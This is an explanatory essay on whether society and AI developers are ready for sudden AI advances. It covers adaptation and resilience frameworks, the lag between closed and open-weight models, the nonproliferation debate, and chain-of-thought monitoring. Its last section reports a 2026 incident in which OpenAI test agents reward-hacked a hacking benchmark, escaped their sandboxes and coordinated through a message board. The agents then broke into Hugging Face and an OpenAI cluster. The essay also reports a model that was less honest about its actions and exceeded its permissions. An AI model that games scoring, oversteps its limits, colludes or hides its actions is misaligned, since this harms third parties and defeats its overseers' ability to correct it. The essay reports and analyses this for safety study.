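# Is society prepared for sudden advances in AI?

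## What does it mean to be prepared for an AI shock?

Many researchers doubt that the companies building artificial intelligence (AI), or the people who have to live with what they release, are ready for a sudden jump in what AI can do. One of these researchers, Miles Brundage, worked for over six years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, most recently as its Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Brundage left in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote of the company and its closest rivals that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and said that the world was not ready either.

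He admitted that he was using "ready for AGI" loosely. He thought it misleading to suggest, as the phrase does, that there is a single line AI either has or has not crossed, so he used it as shorthand for "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". By that definition nobody is ready in general, because a company can be ready to run this year's model and still be quite unready for the next one.

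Brundage also distinguished between whether the company and the world were ready in 2024 and whether they were on track to be ready when they needed to be, since they could be unready in 2024 and still prepare in time. He gave no firm answer to the second question. He thought it depended on how safety culture developed inside the companies, how regulation changed their incentives and how hard the safety problems turned out to be, though he considered the gaps large enough to occupy the rest of his career. These are a well-placed insider's judgements rather than measurements, but they carry some weight because he expected OpenAI's leadership to agree with them.

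A newer standard comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes the foundation's aim as making society's ability to harness AI grow as fast as AI's capabilities. This is a useful way to think about whether society is on track, although a society that is already behind would stay behind even if it kept pace.

An AI shock is a harm or disruption that arrives faster than institutions normally adjust, because AI systems have gained a new capability or an existing one has spread. Institutions normally adjust slowly. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post on AI risk, recounts that road deaths rose with the number of cars and began to fall only around 1970. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all helped. Serious measures against smoking came decades after the danger was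 widely understood.

### Safe systems and a society that can cope

Being prepared for an AI shock involves both technical safety readiness and social capacity. Technical safety readiness is how well developers can make an AI system behave as intended, check that it does, and contain it when it does not. Social capacity is the ability of people and institutions outside the AI developers to limit the harm from a given AI capability. Brundage made almost the same distinction between OpenAI's readiness to look after powerful systems and the world's readiness to manage them, which in his view included regulating OpenAI.

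Either half can fail without the other. Even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, employers could use such systems to replace staff faster than the staff could find other work. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a slower case, in which company boards, ministries and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Nobody intends any harm, but eventually people no longer oversee important decisions.

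Conversely, technical safety can fail while society copes. For example, a fraudster may use a cleverly worded request (a "jailbreak") to get a convincing scam email from a chatbot, only for the victim's spam filter to block it. Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons to expect technical safeguards to fail. The French developer Mistral has released some models without safeguards so that users could build and test their own. Small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model once they have a copy. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

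The two halves are not fully independent. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It is hard to see how even very capable institutions would make up for that technical failure. The two halves also depend on each other for information. Hospitals, banks and regulators can hardly plan for a developer's failures if they cannot check its safety claims. Since leaving OpenAI, Brundage has worked largely on this problem. He founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for outside audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of how those companies handle safety and security.

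### New capabilities and new users

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is far from the frontier now. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to guide, stresses that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A hosting site can take the model down, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

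These two kinds of model correspond, roughly, to two kinds of shock. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the difference with a small formal model. Let $i$ be the money that a developer spends on computing power for training. A function $f_h$ turns that money into a number of calculations, depending on how good and how cheap the chips are. Another function, $f_a$, turns the calculations into performance $p$, depending on how good the algorithms are. So

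$$p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same $i$ buys a higher $p$ each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and at the highest levels of investment it produces abilities that no AI system had before. The money needed to reach a fixed $p$ also falls each year, so more people can afford it, which they call the access effect. For example, training a program to label images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. Both terms come from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

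The developer that spends the most is the first to train a model with a given dangerous ability. Later a mid-sized company can train one, and later still an individual can. By then, the biggest spender has a stronger model.

An advance can seem sudden without a jump in either curve. A model whose test scores rise smoothly can still pass the point where it becomes useful for a new task, as language models did when their text became coherent enough for chatbots. Pilz and colleagues note that most of these thresholds are gradual on close inspection, but that fast progress can still look like a jump to people who only see the finished product. They add that developers who test poorly may miss a dangerous ability in their own model until the public has it.

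The formal model leaves out the fastest ways access to a capability can spread, as its authors acknowledge. Falling costs spread a capability over years, but a developer who publishes an AI model's weights, or a thief who steals them, can spread it in a day without any advance in the technology.

A sudden gain in capability begins with a handful of companies, which a government could in principle monitor, but it may come with little warning. Sudden access to an existing capability gives it to far more people, though someone has usually had a chance to study it by then. How long they have had depends on the adaptation buffer, the time between when a leading developer first reaches a dangerous capability and when that capability becomes widely available.

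### From a trained model to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues break the route from an AI system to its bad effects into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message to one person, using details about them to win their trust.

First, a company develops a general-purpose model that can write such messages. The model then diffuses, meaning that people outside the company can use it. A criminal uses it to automatically produce tailored emails in bulk to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when one of those emails works and the criminal gets into the firm's confidential files. The impact is whatever follows from that. Here, the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people die as a result.

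Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much AI help raises a person's success at a task, compared with the other tools available. Criminals wrote spear-phishing emails long before AI could help them, so AI is responsible only for the uplift it gives them.

Society can intervene before each of the five steps. Capability-modifying interventions come before the first two steps and change which AI capabilities developers build or who can use them. Adaptation comes before the other three and reduces the harm from a capability without changing the capability or its spread.

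| Type of measure | Step it acts on | In the spear-phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Development intervention | Development | The company trains its model to turn down requests for deceptive messages |
| Diffusion intervention | Diffusion | The company runs the model only on its own servers and closes the accounts of customers who break its terms |
| Avoidance | Use | Firms make the names and contact details of their staff harder to find; the threat of prosecution puts criminals off |
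| Defence | Initial harm | Firms train staff to spot phishing, flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval |
| Remedy | Impact | The manufacturer keeps misleading documents among the real ones; the government gives staff with practical know-how less reason to go and work for the foreign state |

A measure's place in the table depends on the stage at which it takes effect, which can differ from when people carry it out. Prosecution happens after a crime, but it counts as avoidance because the prospect of it deters people from committing one. The decoy documents count as remedy, even though they are put on the server before any break-in, because they only have an effect once the thief has them.

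The right remedy also depends on the impact. For the same kind of attack on ordinary people's savings instead of a weapons firm, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives insurance or a compensation scheme as the remedy. Bernardi and colleagues therefore advise choosing a specific use, harm or impact first and working out the other steps from it.

Climate policy has a similar split between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, and they argue that work on more advanced AI systems has focused too heavily on controlling the models. Control gets harder as more developers build them. They cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Control can also block legitimate uses, since a model that knows no virology can't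 help medical students with the subject, just as it can't help bioterrorists. Bernardi and colleagues want both adaptation and control, which can support each other. For example, a staged release, in which a company widens access to a model step by step, is a diffusion intervention, but its main benefit may be the time it gives everyone else to adapt.

The line between the two categories is less clear than it looks in the table. Bernardi and colleagues' defences against the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers include heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish. That is technical safety research, which by their own definitions belongs at least partly with the development interventions. The line is clear enough for phishing, but it blurs as the AI system itself becomes the source of the danger.

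### Adapting more than once

A firm that has trained its staff to spot scam emails written with last year's AI model may need to train them again when a new model comes out. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a cycle with three steps.

The cycle starts with finding and assessing risks. Before a model exists, large purchases of computing power are a clue to where new capabilities will appear. Before release, the developer or an outside tester can test the model for dangerous abilities. For spear phishing, testers might compare how often people fall for its emails and for emails written by humans. After release, usage figures and incident reports provide further evidence. Public attention is a poor substitute for this work. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search. OpenAI has a commercial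 interest in saying so, but if it is even partly right, many of the people who would need to start the cycle have not noticed a reason to.

The next step is to choose a response. Some responses already exist and only need to be compared on costs and side effects, ideally in a controlled trial. For example, a trial could test whether an hour of staff training prevents more computer break-ins than a better email filter. Other responses still have to be invented, as the airbag once was.

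The last step is to put the chosen measures in place, check whether they work, and then expand, alter or drop them. Bernardi and colleagues expect many good ideas to stall at this step. The people who must act may not share an understanding of the problem, institutions may lack money or skilled staff, and a measure that needs several countries to act may be delayed by the slowest. They also see a danger in the cycle's pace. Some damage is permanent, and a society can learn by repeating the cycle only if the first round leaves it able to try again.

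### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Their examples for cyberattacks also apply to ordinary targets, such as a dental practice whose computers a criminal wants to lock until the dentist pays a ransom.

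- **Resist:** staff need a code from their phones as well as a password to log in, so a stolen password alone does not let the criminal in.
- **Absorb:** the network has separate compartments, and the practice can cut off the infected machines while a backup system keeps appointments running.
- **Recover:** the practice restores its patient records from copies that it keeps offline, and pays nothing.
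- **Adapt:** the practice reports the attack to a body that collects such incidents, and it and others change their set-up before the next one.

In this list, "adapt" means changing a system so that the next shock does less damage. Bernardi and colleagues use the word more broadly, so that all four entries count as adaptation because none of them acts on the AI model. In their terms, the phone code is a defence and the offline copies are a remedy. The broader sense is more useful for asking what society can do about a capability that is already available.

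Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-related harms in particular. But they give an example of why the measures cannot be judged one organisation at a time. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

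## How much time is there between a new capability and its spread?

The adaptation buffer comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. Toner agrees with supporters of nonproliferation on most of the problem, including that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, and that society cannot reliably stop them. But she doubts that permanently keeping such models from most people is the answer. She expects the capabilities to spread anyway and wants society to use the time before then to adapt.

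Toner measures the buffer from a clear forecast of a dangerous capability. If the forecast comes before any model has the capability, the buffer is longer than the lag between the first such model and its imitators. If nobody forecasts the capability, the buffer starts only when somebody notices that a finished model has it.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how close the leading companies are to AGI has a frontier target, so it can concentrate on the few largest and most expensive systems. A government that wants to stop novices from getting AI help with an attack on the power grid has a fixed-capability target. The skill needed for the attack stays roughly the same while the cost of building a model with that skill falls, so the government has more and more developers to watch.

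Better chips and algorithms explain part of the fall in cost, as in Pilz and colleagues' access effect. Imitation probably explains some more. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs and gains some of that model's ability without repeating all the work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) describes a widespread belief that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. Toner's rule of thumb is that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

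The price of using a given capability falls too. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task on computer security tasks that it could always solve. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released five months later, solved the same tasks just as reliably for $0.28 each. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so the real cost of running the open model may differ.

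Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which bomb-makers need less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and catch fewer people.

She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by running trials that measure how much a model helps people with steps towards a bioweapon. The other is to delay wide access for a limited time. She thinks it is valuable that companies keep their newest models private and that open equivalents appear only months or years later.

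### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers can't observe wide availability directly, so they usually measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January.

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day $t$ it takes the best open-weight model available, with score $O_t$. It then looks for the latest day $s$ on which the best model in the world, with score $F_s$, was not clearly better than that open model. The lag is

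$$L(t) = t - \max\{s \le t : \Pr(O_t > F_s) \ge 0.05\}.$$

The probability comes from drawing random samples of the benchmark results and recalculating the index on each one. The test is generous, because the open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be the higher of the two, the average lag rose to six months.

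Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on best estimates Kimi was at least five months behind. But both scores are uncertain by several points, and their ranges overlap so much that the models could easily count as equal under the generous test.

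Even six months may underestimate the lag between closed and open models. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. The analysis *how far behind are open models* (2026) tested the first point on 17 benchmarks, including one run by the people who wrote it. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By the spring of 2026, the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

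The likely explanation is that some open-weight developers train their models towards the public tests, perhaps unintentionally. The authors suspect that the gap on real work is even larger, but call this speculation. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private tests, which may have raised its models' scores.

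These are averages over subjects such as mathematics and programming, but someone preparing for cyberattacks needs to know about hacking in particular. AISI tested this directly by giving models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those for people with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

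AISI also used longer simulated attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore gives the lag on cyber capabilities as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models it had tested in 2025. It puts less weight on the simulations because it has fewer of them. Its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

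Later measurements conflict on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. By November 2026 Epoch AI had a separate index for cyber capabilities, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to place Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the frontier, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. But in November Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a popular index of general ability, against 65 for the leading closed model. The two findings are compatible, because a lag in days measures how long ago the frontier passed the open model's level, and the frontier may have moved a long way since.

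The lag also varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Four months is a cautious planning figure for 2026 because it is near the short end of a range of about three to ten months.

### Why the lag is not quite the buffer

All these studies measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. A hospital or a bank needs to know when open models will be as good as today's closed ones, and no one can measure that yet. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. AISI said its own figures could not predict when open models would repeat those jumps.

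Defenders may have less time than the lag, because a criminal with a jailbreak or stolen weights doesn't have to wait for an open model. They may also have more, because developers can test a new model before releasing it, and not everyone can run a model on their own computer once its weights are published. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports the analyst firm RedMonk's judgement that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run on their own machines. People can still run it on rented computers.

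A capability can also spread while it is still unreliable. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model after its release and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before that date. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also failed in all 41 attempts to turn a known flaw in Chrome's code into full control over what the program does, while the best models succeeded about half the time.

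Kimi K3 was well behind on those averages, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts at "The Last Ones". If its true chance of success is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). One success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, a small company with poor security could plausibly be in danger well before open models match the best closed ones.

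### How fast capabilities advance, and how much warning there is

GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's general index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. Scores rose by about 10 points a year between the first two models and by about 13 points a year since then. Each score could be off by several points, so the difference between the two rates is only weak evidence of acceleration.

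Progress on particular tasks has been much less even. In the furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. In "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, the best closed model in November 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far as GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps. Eight months later, in July 2026, the best models averaged 28.5 steps.

A defender needs to forecast a particular capability, and a steady rise in a general index doesn't show in which month a model will be able to take over a company's network. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI systems as grown rather than designed. A developer trains a model for months and then examines it to find out what it can do. If that is right, the clear forecast that starts Toner's buffer may often come only after training has finished.

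Bioweapons are the best example of an earlier warning. In 2025 Toner pointed to OpenAI's safety document for its research tool Deep Research, which said that the company's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". She took this as a clear forecast and concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. The warning named a capability and a group of users, which gave health officials something to prepare for, but it did not say when anyone with a rented computer would have the same help.

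In cybersecurity the warning was shorter. AISI had tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, yet the models of April 2026 brought some of the biggest jumps in its records. International warnings to defenders followed those results. Some people may have foreseen the jumps, but many defenders were warned only after the models existed. Their buffer was at best the time until open models caught up.

The lag itself is also hard to forecast. Tom's Hardware suggested in November 2026 that Chinese models, which are often open-weight, might fall up to nine months behind the frontier. Within a few weeks, Raschka calculated that one of them was about three months behind. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since the restrictions behind it may take longer to have an effect, but a hospital would be unwise to count on nine months.

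### Slack

Whether a buffer is long enough depends on who has to use it. Slack is the buffer minus the time a defender needs to detect the danger, decide what to do and deploy the response:

$$\text{slack} = B - (T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{deploy}}).$$

If the slack is positive, the defender finishes preparing before the capability is widely available. If it is negative, attackers can use the capability for a time before the defender is ready.

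Suppose AI models learn to exploit a kind of software flaw common in medical equipment, and the buffer is four months. A software supplier that sends out automatic updates needs one month after learning of the danger to protect its customers, so it has three months to spare. A hospital whose scanners run on old software that can't be updated needs 18 months to approve, buy and install replacements, so it is 14 months short. These times are invented, but the table shows that the result depends little on which estimate of the lag is right.

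| Buffer | Supplier that needs 1 month | Hospital that needs 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months to spare | 14 months short |
| 7 months | 6 months to spare | 11 months short |
| 10 months | 9 months to spare | 8 months short |

With a four-month buffer, the hospital would have had to start 14 months before anyone had a clear forecast. It can only do that by preparing for dangers in general, for instance by refusing to buy equipment that nobody can update. Its other option is a faster response. If it could disconnect the scanners from the rest of its network in two months, it would have two months to spare against attacks that arrive over that network, and could replace the scanners later.

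Defenders also have to wait for each other. If the hospital's newer machines depend on the supplier's update, the hospital can't begin installing it until the supplier has finished, which leaves only three of the four months. Threats may overlap as well. If models gained a new dangerous capability every six months, a hospital on an 18-month replacement cycle would face two more problems before it had solved the first. The same staff and money would have to cover all three, so each response would probably take longer than it would alone.

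### Restrict access, or prepare for it to spread?

People who have less time than they need to prepare for a new capability will naturally ask for more. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) want governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states. They call this nonproliferation, after the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

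Under the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that records where each chip goes. Inspectors would check that the chip was still there, and its software could disable it if it entered a prohibited country. AI companies would protect their models' weights against theft by terrorists and leaks by staff. They would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who need fuller access, such as virologists. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it unrealistic to protect weights from a superpower's spies. But they want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, because no one can undo such a release.

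Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea that society could simply defend itself, because they think attackers have the advantage in the worst cases. A new virus can spread while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many old viruses still have no cure. Known flaws in power grids and water systems stay open for years or even decades, a problem called "patch lag", because some of these systems must run without a break, some use software whose maker has gone out of business, and some only work with outdated programs. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. They would also let technologies that favour defence spread freely.

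Toner replies that the plan targets a fixed capability with tools suited to controlling the most advanced models. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance, and infer that controlling chips would greatly limit what rogue actors can do. Their argument is reasonable for who can build the most advanced models, but the computing power needed for any given skill keeps falling, and export controls can't stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement. Toner expects that governments would need ever more surveillance to enforce the ban, and that the ban would work less well each year.

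She would use the buffer for large defensive projects. Governments could teach the operators of critical infrastructure about coming threats and help them change their security. Software companies could build the best AI models into widely used defensive tools before attackers get equivalents. She suggests better disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment to defend against biological attacks. She offers these ideas as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

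Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, favour resilience over restrictions in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think restrictions can delay dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because the methods for building AI are well known and there is no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. A government that wanted more time would have to license new models, ban open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish. They worry that it would have to expand those powers for each new technology. If it had neglected other defences, a single discovery that made training cheaper could make the whole strategy fail at once.

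Kapoor and Narayanan also give examples of society absorbing dangerous tools. The US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, then backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Fuzzers, which look for flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was much rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites. They do not discuss the fact that a fuzzer only finds flaws and a person still has to carry out the attack, while several of the models in AISI's tests have carried out a simulated attack from start to finish.

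*Superintelligence Strategy* came out before either reply, but its point about patch lag is still a strong objection to both. Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals, schools and power grids among the organisations at real risk. They argue elsewhere that firms adopt AI slowly, but acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for that process. In response, they say governments should fund AI-assisted security testing for these organisations and pay experts to report flaws. They concede that governments have so far done too little of this, partly because it needs money, laws and many agencies working together, which is much harder than issuing an order to a few AI companies.

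Some evidence suggests that restrictions can slow rivals down. According to Tom's Hardware, the US government tightened its rules on renting chips in Asia to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases as a result. Anthropic and others have also made their models harder to distil, which Tom's Hardware gives as the reason a lag of three to six months might grow to nine. If so, restrictions would add three to six months, which would help a hospital that was nearly ready but not one that needed another 14 months.

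Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. @IT reports that the company used an open-weight GLM model instead. In July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Such a ban would stop law-abiding companies from using the models but would do little to stop criminals who already had copies.

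In practice the two sides are closer than their arguments suggest. Toner supports limited delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting the most advanced systems may help in the short run. They also think that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. Toner has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start, which is close to her own position. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after that. Hendrycks and colleagues think some capabilities are so dangerous, and so hard to defend against, that ordinary people should never get them. Their case is strongest for engineered viruses and weakest for attacks on software that its maker can update in a month.

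Toner admits that her strategy could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might find it too hard to change their systems in time. She is most pessimistic about a world in which several new kinds of attack arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and international conflict. She writes that in such a world, "I don't particularly like our chances". Faster progress would also hurt nonproliferation, because better algorithms would put each dangerous capability within reach of more people sooner.

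## Is technical safety research ready for today's systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models, without any person telling them to. An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer over many steps, for example by running code or visiting websites. Nobody had released, stolen or copied the main model behind the attack, so an adaptation buffer counted from public release would have given Hugging Face no time to prepare.

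That summer, OpenAI fell short on every part of technical safety readiness: making models behave as intended (alignment), checking that they do, and containing failures.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

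Before the attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, began leaving each other messages, and eventually reached the internet. The best account of what they did there is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

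METR found that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting their flags. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online, but in both accounts they were trying to get a better test score.

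At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then went back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert flagged the activity on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face's servers began and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says any important removals are disclosed there. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, notes in a summary that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The scale of the attack and the agents' reasons for it therefore have independent support, while most claims about the safeguards rely on OpenAI's own statements.

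### Making models behave as intended

One cause was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that during one training run for the main model in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code, or probed the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in July. Reward hacking is a difficult problem for alignment research because the training that makes a model good at hard tasks can also teach it to cheat.

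OpenAI identified three other causes. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible. They communicated without permission. They adopted goals from each other. For example, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because this went beyond its task. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent ran the code.

Other agents refused. Some called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and left the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. So the models' ethical training had some effect, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a few that misbehaved could recruit many more.

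OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is good news for people who use ChatGPT, though the test is OpenAI's own. It also suggests that much of the good behaviour comes from those instructions and software, which researchers may remove when they test what the model can do.

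A newer model can also be less aligned than the one before. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest with users about which actions it had taken and would push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

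OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the public got the model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as normal business. But OpenAI had said in August that it was developing training to keep models within their permissions, and a month later it had a model that was worse at staying within them than its predecessor.

### Checking that they do

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another AI system can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. OpenAI already did this for many training runs and for most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it had not switched the monitors on for the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already used the findings of its investigation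 to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

Such monitoring works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out. Somewhat reassuringly, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control what appears in their chains of thought. But it also found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. If that continues, developers will lose one of their best sources of evidence. Much of what anyone knows about the July attack comes from the plans and doubts that the agents wrote down.

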